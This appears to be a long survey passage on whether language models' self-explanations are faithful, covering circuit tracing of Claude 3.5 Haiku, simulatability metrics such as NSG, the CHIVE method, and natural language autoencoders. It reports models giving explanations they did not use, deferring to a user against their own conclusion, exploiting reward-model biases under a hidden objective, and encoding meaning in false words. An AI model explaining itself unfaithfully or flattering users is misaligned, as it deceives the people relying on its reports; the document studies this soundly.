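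In another case, Haiku did explain its answer. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with abdominal pain, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Asked which other symptom to check for, Haiku answered visual disturbances and explained that the symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, but features representing it were active before Haiku answered. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku's most likely suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders that its other active features represented.

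This is a post-hoc explanation with an added claim, and the experiment shows that the diagnosis helped determine the answer. However, the researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, a stronger change than removing them. As with unnatural text, a model may respond to such a change in ways that reveal little about its normal behaviour.

### Carrying the one

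Lindsey and colleagues also found an explanation that did not match the computation. They asked Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools.

The graph showed two paths working in parallel. One added "something near 36" to "something near 60" to get a total near 92. The other used only the last digits: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95. The graph contained no step for carrying a 1.

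The explanation is partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the model used an estimate of the total where the explanation says it carried. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own methods for doing arithmetic without writing out the steps.

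Tests based on text would probably not detect this error, because the only false part of the explanation is the claim that Haiku used this procedure. Every calculation is correct, and Haiku would presumably confirm each one in a new conversation. If a researcher changed 59 to 58, both the answer and the explanation would probably change to match.

### How far one traced case generalises

The addition case shows that a model can give a correct answer and then explain it with a valid procedure that it did not use, but not how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs and say the selection is biased, because their tools gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Arithmetic may also be unusually prone to this mismatch, since models and schoolchildren learn it so differently. In the preeclampsia case, the same model gave a reason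 that did influence its answer.

The evidence that Haiku did not carry the 1 is also weaker than the evidence that it used the other two paths. The replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly, and the graph represents the difference as error terms that nobody can interpret, which could contain a carrying step. The path for last digits has better support, because the researchers also found its features in other contexts and intervened on them. In one of these contexts, Haiku was completing a citation and had to work out the year from the journal's volume number, which ended in 6. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

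The same difficulty affects Anthropic's findings about chains of thought. When Claude computed the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for an intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. This is direct evidence that the written step was part of the computation. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes reported a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. Their tools could in principle have missed it, although Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes worked backwards from a suggested answer to steps that would lead to it.

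Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. Researchers could therefore use tracing to examine individual explanations, but not to estimate how often a model's explanations are faithful.

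## Predicting the model's behaviour from its explanation

Tracing takes too long to use on thousands of explanations, but a faster test needs only the model's answers. Mayne and colleagues base it on the principle that reading a faithful explanation should help an observer better predict the model's answers to similar questions. Researchers call this property simulatability, because the observer tries to simulate the model. The explanation can use any words and add any facts, because the test measures only the predictions.

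### Explanations that give away the answer

In the simplest version of this test, an observer sees a question and the model's explanation, and the score is how often the observer correctly predicts the model's answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, pointed out that an explanation can score well by repeating the answer. In one example, the model had to choose what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. It chose "exhaustion" and explained that "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted."

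Hase and colleagues say that an explanation leaks if the observer can name the answer from the explanation alone. By their estimate, about 85 percent of the human explanations in CoS-E leak, and about 97 percent of those in e-SNLI. They don't consider this a fault, since a good explanation will often imply its answer, but they wanted to stop leaks from dominating the score. They therefore measured how much the explanation improved the observer's accuracy, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and gave the two groups equal weight:

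LAS = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy from 70 to 90 percent, while the other ten lower it from 60 to 50 percent. The overall gain is 17 points, but the leakage-adjusted score is ½ (20 − 10) = 5 because it weights the two groups equally.

The observer was a T5-Base network. On e-SNLI, when a network explained an answer it had already chosen, the observer named that answer 99.97 percent of the time, but the explanations' adjusted score was only 4.3, the same as for human explanations. When a similar network explained without being given its answer, the observer was still 93.7 percent accurate, but the adjusted score was −15.8. The best predictor of a high rating from crowdworkers was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

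This adjustment leaves at least two problems. Hase and colleagues trained the observer on the model's own explanations, so it could learn that certain phrasings go with certain answers, whatever the explanations claimed. The observer also only had to predict an answer the model had already given, which is a weak test of a general rule.

### Predicting answers to other questions

Chen and colleagues (2023) measured counterfactual simulatability, which is how well observers can use a model's explanation to predict its answers to new questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", an observer should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The model added this rule to the input, and the penguin question tests whether the model applies it, even though the rule is false.

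For each explanation, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote ten new yes-or-no questions. People then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. The researchers dropped the roughly 40 percent of questions for which it implied neither answer. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave the implied answer. Generality is one minus the average similarity between those questions, so it is higher when an explanation applies to more varied cases.

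On StrategyQA, precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, it was 81 percent with a chain of thought and 84 percent with post-hoc explanations. Guessing would give about 50 percent. As a check, the researchers made a model explain the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83 to 38 percent. Precision had almost no correlation with people's ratings of plausibility (0.01 to 0.02). Noise in the ratings can't explain this near-absence of correlation, because different raters' scores correlated at nearly 0.4.

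Some of the failures may occur because the observer and the model use different background information. In the hummingbird example, the model gives the pea's weight as 1 gram, and the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. An observer who knows that a bill weighs about 1 gram will predict yes. If the model puts a bill's weight at 3 grams, it will answer no, and the explanation will score lower even though the model used the stated weight for the pea both times.

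Chen and colleagues recognised that observers may mispredict a model whose beliefs differ from their own. In their example, a model that doesn't think pigs are omnivores could explain that omnivores can use chopsticks and still deny that pigs can. They told observers to follow the explanation where it applied and otherwise use human knowledge, because finding out what the model believes for every question would take too long. That makes the test practical, but it penalises a faithful explanation whenever the model has an unusual belief about something the explanation doesn't mention.

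Precision also lacks a baseline. If an observer could have predicted 80 percent of the answers without the explanation, a precision of 80 percent is no evidence that the explanation helped.

### Measuring how much the explanation helps

Mayne and colleagues added that baseline. A predictor, which is another language model, sees a question, the answer given by the model under study, and a related question. It predicts the answer to the related question, first without the explanation and then with it. The normalized simulatability gain, or NSG, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

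NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, NSG is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30 percent of the predictor's errors. A negative score means the explanations made the predictions worse.

To limit the dollar-bill problem, the researchers took both questions from existing data instead of having a model write them. Six datasets consisted of records of, for example, heart patients, employees and bank customers, which the researchers turned into short descriptions. The two records in a pair differed in at most two features. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, contained traffic dilemmas. The questions made from records already contain most of the relevant facts, so the explanations have less need to add facts like the pea's weight. They are more likely to add a rule, such as how a patient's age affects the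 risk of heart disease.

The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, and used five predictors. NSG was positive for every model, from 11.0 percent for the smallest Qwen 3 to 36.5 percent for Gemma 3 4B. The table shows eight of the models, and its last column is the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | NSG (%) | All predictors wrong (%) |
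|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Very small models did worst, but above a modest size, larger models did not do consistently better. More reasoning before the answer hardly helped either. For the Qwen 3 models, the short explanations written for users were more useful for predicting the models' behaviour than the full chains of thought, which were about five times as long.

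Some errors were unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. A predictor who knew each model's most common answers would reach an estimated NSG of 77.8 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B. Random variation therefore explains only part of the shortfall.

NSG also depends on the predictor. Explanations improved accuracy by 11 to 12 points for the three weaker predictors, but by only about 5 points for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, because those two already predicted well without explanations. All the predictors also tended to predict a new answer when the model kept its old one. Qwen 3 32B made this mistake in 39 percent of such cases without explanations and in 20 percent with them. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting the predictor's bias, which an explanation could do without describing how the model decided.

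All five predictors were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also had people predict answers to variants of StrategyQA questions before and after seeing an explanation. Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive.

### Whether another model's explanation works as well

If any sensible explanation would help the predictor, a positive NSG is weak evidence that the model has described its own reasons. Mayne and colleagues tested whether it would by replacing each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The table averages the top three models in each family.

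| Family | NSG with own explanation (%) | NSG with another model's explanation (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

In every family, predictors did better with a model's own explanation than with another model's, and the confidence intervals for the differences exclude zero. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The related question described an employee with more education and a longer time at the company, and the two models gave different answers. All five predictors were right when they had a model's own explanation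 and wrong when they had the other model's.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. In an online summary of the paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues add that this does not necessarily mean models can observe their own reasoning. They may instead have learned facts about their own behaviour during training.

The same table can support a less optimistic reading. Explanations written by another model produced between 88 and 95 percent of the gain, although that model had no access to the process it was explaining. Those explanations could still be accurate, since models trained on similar text may well decide for similar reasons. But only the remaining 5 to 12 percent of the gain is evidence that a model's explanation draws on something particular to that model.

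### Rules that fail on the next question

GPT-5.2's traffic dilemma is one of the cases that misled every predictor. GPT-5.2 explained its answer with a principle of inaction, which was an added claim because nothing in the prompt required it. The predictors wrongly expected GPT-5.2 to follow the principle again when the sexes were swapped. When an explanation adds a rule like this, a failed prediction is direct evidence that the rule did not determine the answer as the explanation implied.

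The last column of the NSG table includes every case in which all five predictors were wrong when they had the explanation, including questions they would also have got wrong without it. Its rates of roughly 5 to 15 percent may therefore overstate how often explanations mislead.

Explanations were least useful on the moral dilemmas, where the average NSG was 6.0 percent, compared with 42.8 percent on the diabetes records. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 percent on the dilemmas, meaning that predictors did much worse with its explanations than without them. Scores were also low on the social-bias benchmark that contains the bake-sale question, at 9.4 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9 percent for Gemma 3 27B.

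Hidden prejudice does not seem to be the usual cause of misleading explanations. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left race and marital status out of its explanation of an income prediction, even though the prediction changed when those two features changed. Across all models, though, changes in race, sex or age on the income task did not make misleading explanations more common. The largest increase came from an ordinary medical factor, radiation therapy. Misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when two breast cancer patients differed in whether they had received it as when they did not differ.

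The score can also penalise honest explanations. In another dilemma with equal numbers on both sides, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked one "arbitrarily only to fulfill the requirement to choose". If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but it gave the predictors no basis for predicting the model's behaviour.

### Unexpected behaviour on real prompts

Patient records and traffic dilemmas are tidy compared with what people usually ask a model. *Would this change your answer?*, which appeared in August 2026, describes CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated way to find and explain odd behaviour in response to real prompts:

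1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from a public collection of conversations between users and chatbots.
2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30 percent of the time.
3. An investigating agent proposes causes and tests them, typically with 5 to 15 experiments. Each experiment edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs in new answers.
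4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B explained a short function called randomNum, whose two parameters were named "max" and "min". Given the values 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The agent suspected that the parameter names caused the error. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors from 26 in 30 answers to 1 in 30. The error rate was about 57 percent with "upper" and "lower", and about 20 percent with "range" and "offset". Removing the surrounding code made no real difference. The agent, not Gemma, proposed this explanation, a rule that was not stated in the prompt. It was supported by tests on new names and against a rival explanation.

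The same method exposed the error in the *Phineas and Ferb* case. The prompt listed 14 shows and asked for a story about two of them. *Phineas and Ferb* was first in the list, and Qwen3-8B chose it every time, citing its fame. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers, about as often as a random choice of two shows would. The model's added claim that the show is famous is true, but the show's position affected the choice far more.

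In another case, the cause was stored knowledge that the chain of thought mostly left out. A user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". Qwen3-8B portrayed him as seeking peace in 29 of 30 answers, but when a fictional name replaced his, it portrayed the character that way in only 3 of 30. In 27 of the 30 original chains, the model planned the story without mentioning how it would portray Wilson. In the other three, it stated as fact that he was neutral. That added claim contradicted the prompt, but it made those three chains a better guide to the answer than the 27 that omitted it.

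CHIVE also tested models' own explanations of such behaviour. Predictors judged whether a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. The claim that an edit would do so was counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 percentage points and false if it was at most 15. None of the five predictors, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted better with explanations by Qwen3-8B or Qwen3.5-397B than from the conversation alone.

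This seems to conflict with the positive results of Mayne and colleagues, but the tasks were very different. The CHIVE researchers suggest that models may explain their classifications of structured records better than they explain their mistakes on open-ended prompts. The researchers also selected behaviour because it was unexpected, which probably favours cases that a model can't explain well. Together, the studies suggest that explanations help most when the question already lists the relevant factors and the explanation needs to add the least.

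### Training models to be predictable

Researchers can use a prediction test to train a model's explanations as well as score them. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, pair each question with a variant and have the model answer both. Another language model, the simulator, reads the chain of thought for the original question and predicts the answer to the variant. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its chain of thought until the simulator predicts correctly, for up to ten attempts. Training then makes the model more likely to produce chains that led to correct predictions and less likely to produce those that didn't.

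In one set of experiments, the original question contained a hint, such as a user's opinion, and the variant did not. The score was the geometric mean of two rates: how often the simulator detected a hint that had changed the answer, and how often it correctly judged that a hint had not changed it. With gpt-oss-120b, training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On questions about whether one sentence implies another, the detection rate rose from 12 to 87 percent, while false alarms stayed below 3 percent. The low false-alarm rate rules out the simplest shortcut, which is to say in every explanation that the hint changed the answer.

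After training, the model was asked whether a woman had done wrong by eating her husband's last donut. Its reasoning concluded that she had, but the user had suggested otherwise, so it wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. The training had made the model more open about deferring to the user but had not made it defer less.

In the other experiments, a language model wrote the variants, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a different substance. Hase and Potts kept only variants on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the correct answer, so that the simulator would have to rely on the chain. These variants test background facts and rules more directly than hints do, but accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, it rose because the model's answers became easier to predict even without the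 chain. Accuracy did not improve on MMLU, which mainly tests knowledge.

The benefits were also narrow. With Qwen3-235B, training on hints in favour of an answer raised the score for such hints from 34 to 72 percent, but raised the score for hints against an answer only from 53 to 57 percent. Hase and Potts found no transfer between the hint experiments and the more general ones.

CHIVE instead trained models to answer yes or no to whether an edit would change their behaviour. It measured success with AUROC, the chance that a predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On new investigations, both trained models scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations but was judging another model's behaviour. Training models to write full explanations worked less well. Those explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because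 they confidently described specific effects and were often wrong.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and vice versa, so this experiment gave no sign of privileged self-knowledge.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a newer study, points the other way. It trained Qwen3.6-27B, partly on CHIVE-style edits, to take on an "observer" role that answers questions about what the model did or would do. The observer's average AUROC was 0.907 on tests such as detecting flattery and cheating, compared with 0.684 and 0.647 for two larger outside models trained on the same data. This is good evidence that access to the model's own computation can help to detect certain behaviour, though it is easier to check whether an answer is flattering than whether a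 particular stated fact led to it.

### Correct predictions from a false explanation

An explanation can predict a model's behaviour well without describing what caused it. Suppose a model answers questions about weight by comparing sizes, but explains each answer by citing two plausible weights. Bigger things are usually heavier, so an observer who trusts the cited weights will predict most answers correctly. The predictions fail only when the bigger object is lighter, as with a beach ball and a brick. If a test set contained few such questions, the false explanation would score almost as well as a true one.

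For some false explanations, useful test questions are even harder to find. Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed that it carried the 1 when adding 36 + 59, but researchers found that the model used two parallel paths instead. Both accounts lead an observer to expect the correct total for any sum, so Haiku's answers can't show which account is right as long as it adds correctly. An observer who can add could also predict those answers without either account.

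Mayne, Kang and colleagues say they study explanatory rather than causal faithfulness, meaning that an explanation should describe the model's reasoning, whether or not its text helped produce the answer. This is a sensible aim for post-hoc explanations, whose text can't have influenced the answer. But "I compared the two weights" is still a claim about what happened inside the model, and correct predictions support it only if other likely accounts of the model's reasoning would have led to different predictions.

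A true and faithful claim can also leave the score unchanged. If the new questions compare the hummingbird with a grain of rice and a watermelon, an observer can predict both answers without knowing that the bird weighs 2 grams, so stating the weight doesn't improve accuracy, even if the model used it. Likewise, in the patient records, a rule about cholesterol helps little unless the two patients' cholesterol differs, and each pair differs in at most two features. NSG also scores the explanation as a whole, so a high score doesn't show which of its claims helped.

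A better question for testing the pea's weight would be "Is a pea heavier than a 1.5-gram coin?" It avoids the dollar-bill problem by stating the coin's weight, and an observer who has read the explanation should predict no. But if the model answers no, this shows only that its estimate of a pea's weight is below 1.5 grams, much as asking it directly in a new conversation would. The model might still have based its original answer on the idea that birds are big.

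When an explanation adds a fact, the prediction test is another test of consistency. The test is more informative when the explanation adds a rule, such as GPT-5.2's principle of inaction, because the model has to act on the rule in new cases and not just repeat it.

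## Text explanations of internal activations

When two accounts of a model's reasoning predict the same answers, only evidence from inside the model can distinguish them, and tracing its features is slow. A faster approach is to train one language model to describe another's activations in words. In the hummingbird example, a researcher could read a description of an activation from just before the answer. If the description mentioned a pea weighing 1 gram, the model might have retrieved that figure before answering. But the description is itself a free-text explanation, so it can also contain added claims.

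### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the natural language autoencoder, or NLA. An autoencoder compresses its input and then rebuilds it, and here the compressed form is English text. An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Training repeats four steps:

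1. Take an activation *h* from one layer of the model under study, at one position in a text.
2. Insert *h* into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word, and have the verbalizer write several descriptions.
3. Have the reconstructor produce a vector from each description, without seeing *h* or the text.
4. Make the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that led to the closest vectors, and adjust the reconstructor so that its vectors come closer too.

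The reward for a description *z* is the negative squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one, *R*(*z*):

reward(*h*, *z*) = −‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and any other scores below 0. This resembles the input reconstruction test, but with a vector to reconstruct instead of a question. Researchers measure overall quality as the share of the variation among activations that the reconstructions capture. This share is 0 for a reconstructor that always produces the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

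The descriptions are readable because both models first train on summaries written by Claude, and because a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to that style. The reward itself does not require readable English. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

The descriptions can capture information that affects the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. When they added it with enough strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the intervention worked only about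 half the time.

Descriptions of the same couplet also quoted a nonexistent earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet". Researchers call details that nothing in the source supports confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. They advise reading the descriptions for themes. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), described the method less cautiously, as "turning Claude's thoughts into text".

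### Useful descriptions full of false details

A description can be informative and still get most of its details wrong. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured these properties separately, with a language model judging each one from different material:

- For usefulness, the judge saw only the description. It had to answer questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense, choose the text's true continuation from ten options, or predict whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.
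- For source support, the judge saw both the text and the description. It split the description into claims and labelled each one supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- For writing, the judge saw only the description and counted unclear, conflicting or repetitive passages.

In one example, the text said that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, his last name as Scott Gellell and his full name as Tracy Ellzell. These names contradict the text and one another, but a reader who saw only the description would still correctly conclude that the text was revealing a person's real name.

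Lek and colleagues scored four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76.3 and 92.6 percent of the claims in the NLAs' explanations were unsupported or contradicted, but the usefulness judge classified the texts correctly 79.4 to 85.7 percent of the time. These rates cover only claims about the text, because the researchers excluded predictions of upcoming text and claims about the model's hidden computation.

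The descriptions were useful for more than identifying broad topics. The researchers also wrote questions whose answers differ between two similar texts, such as who lent the book in "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book." The judge was at chance without a description, but with the right description from late in training, its average score corresponded to a probability of roughly 68 to 82 percent for the correct answer.

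When they repeated the training on three open models, the explanations became more useful as reconstruction improved, but they also contained more unsupported claims and writing defects. The correlation between reconstruction quality and an index of these two problems was 0.78 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.90 for Apertus 8B and 0.96 for Gemma 3 12B. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs. The difference may come from the models or the judges.

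This correlation does not show that better reconstruction causes confabulation, since both could increase with training for other reasons. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose by at most about 11 points during this training, to between 78 and 84 percent, so probably at least two thirds of the claims already lacked support when it began.

### Why a false claim costs so little

If reconstruction error were a good test of truth, a false claim should noticeably increase it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this in October with the released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B. The reconstructor rebuilt a vector from each of several competing descriptions, and the description whose vector was closest to the real activation was selected.

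The right description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations, and it identified its own activation from among 40 in 95.0 percent of cases. In a harder test, another model falsified a single claim in the description and left the rest unchanged, for instance by changing "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of a conversation about trademark compliance. The original won only 60.2 percent of these comparisons, with a 95 percent interval of 47.1 to 72.8 that includes chance. The falsified descriptions still identified the right activation 94.9 percent of the time.

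On average, making one claim in the description false increased the angle between the rebuilt and the real activation by 0.06 degrees. Using the description of another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as the false claim.

The reward formula shows what this means for training. When both vectors have length 1 and the angle between them is θ,

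‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

The reconstructor was already off by about 22 degrees, which gives a reward of −0.1456. Falsifying a claim increases the angle to 22.06 degrees and lowers the reward to −0.1464, while using a description of another conversation increases the angle to 45.86 degrees and lowers the reward to about −0.61. Training therefore strongly favours describing the right conversation but has almost no effect on the choice between "trademark" and "copyright".

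This follows from the objective, which rewards a claim only for moving the rebuilt vector closer to its target and never compares a true description with a false one. Changing one word in a long description moves the vector by about 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to the existing error, so its distance from the target hardly changes.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the example of a state that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". Its description lists these words and explains that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list alone may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, the explanation could be missing or false without affecting the reward.

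When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text hurt it more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld argue that this pattern would be expected if the reward measured closeness to the activation, since true claims are usually the closest.

Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, who initially trained one NLA on implausible descriptions. After reconstruction training, this NLA captured 68 percent of the variation among activations, compared with 70 percent for a normal NLA. A judge found 0.7 percent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the normal NLA.

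### Auditing one claim at a time

Falsifying a single claim might matter in some descriptions even if it makes little difference on average. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) therefore audited 1,517 specific claims from the same Qwen NLA. Another model replaced each claim with a false alternative, and Dingeto measured how much this lowered a reconstruction score that runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The score averaged 0.84 before any changes. Only 2.1 percent of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05, and only 4.2 percent by more than 0.02.

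The score depended mainly on the general content. It was still 0.75 after a paraphrase but fell to 0.04 when Dingeto masked the words that carry meaning. The 2.1 percent is a lower bound because the method has low sensitivity. It recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. An alternative editing model often rewrote more than the intended claim, which made the reconstruction seem about seven times as dependent on individual claims.

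The opposite problem occurs when the reconstruction depends on a false claim. To test for this, Dingeto trained small models on synthetic stories whose facts were known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the verbalizer placed her at a market with a mirror. The score was 0.94, and it fell when "market" or "mirror" was changed. The verbalizer and reconstructor had apparently learned to use these false words as a private code. A separately trained reconstructor hardly responded to such words, so comparing two reconstructors can reveal the code.

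The released systems show little sign of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction, and Denamganaï found that most paraphrases did little damage.

### Rewarding more than the average

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the use of squared distance. The reconstructor must output a single vector, and the best choice points towards the average of all the activations that fit the description. The reward therefore does not reflect information that leaves this average unchanged. In their example, an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. A description that means "left or right" rules out half of these possibilities. But the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four, so this description earns no more reward on average than an empty one.

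Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a copy of the activation blurred with random noise. The reconstructor has to estimate the noise. If the blurred copy lies between right and up, the description "left or right" now helps, because it rules out up. The reward is the negative error of this estimate, added up over many noise levels:

reward(*h*, *z*) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

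Here ε is the noise, ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate, E is the average over random draws of the noise, and λ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. The table compares the released NLAs, the researchers' own versions trained with the usual reward, and Flow-NLA. Anthropic's released set did not include an NLA for Apertus.

| Model described | Training | Texts classified correctly (%) | Claims unsupported or contradicted (%) | Writing defects per description |
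|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Released | 79.4 | 92.6 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Usual reward | 79.7 | 83.7 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 71.9 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Released | 84.7 | 83.1 | 1.78 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Usual reward | 84.2 | 77.8 | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 60.8 | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | Usual reward | 77.5 | 81.3 | 1.50 |
| Apertus 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 72.8 | 0.75 |

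Compared with the usual reward, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims by 8.5 to 17 percentage points and kept classification accuracy about the same. Predictions of whether the model would answer or refuse became slightly worse for Qwen and Apertus and better for Gemma. Most claims still lacked support, and the new reward, like the usual one, does not check them against the text.

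### What the input text already gives away

An accurate description may still tell a person nothing they couldn't learn by reading the input. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested for privileged information, which comes from inside a model and can't be obtained from its input or by prompting it. They studied two methods that predate NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a copy of the model without further training, and LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations.

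Li and colleagues took their questions from tests that earlier researchers had used to show that such methods work. One question asks for the currency of a country named in the input. As a baseline, they gave a model the input text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this baseline was right 64 percent of the time on average, the same as LIT and well above the 38 percent for Patchscopes. With a Ministral model, the baseline scored 68 percent, higher than both methods. Correct answers to these questions are therefore not evidence that a description conveys anything from inside the model.

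The researchers also trained the model under study, but not the describing model, on biographies of invented people. When the countries, foods and other details were invented too, both methods scored zero. When the researchers instead trained only the describing model on the biographies, it gave the right details 12 to 50 percent of the time. The activations came from a model that had not been trained on those details, so the describing model was drawing on its own parametric knowledge.

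Nobody has shown that NLAs fail in the same way, but the problem is hard to rule out because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from earlier research on hidden objectives. That model had been trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study and had learned to exploit most of the reward-model biases the study listed. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the study, even for generic auditing questions such as "What is your hidden goal?", although the NLA's own training data did not mention it. This helped auditors find the cause of the model's behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about the activations, since the verbalizer had inherited the same knowledge. Another result suggests that the activations did matter, because NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention the general idea of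 reward-model biases, although their verbalizers presumably had the same knowledge.

### Absent from the text but present in the activation

A description can include a detail that the text lacks and still be accurate about the activation. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". This is the Korean title of the annals of the Joseon dynasty, and a model reading about Korean records might well activate that association. The claim would then be true of the activation even though it is false of the text. It is much harder to see why an activation would encode "Kristopher Ellis" after the model had read "Di'Jonn Grizzell".

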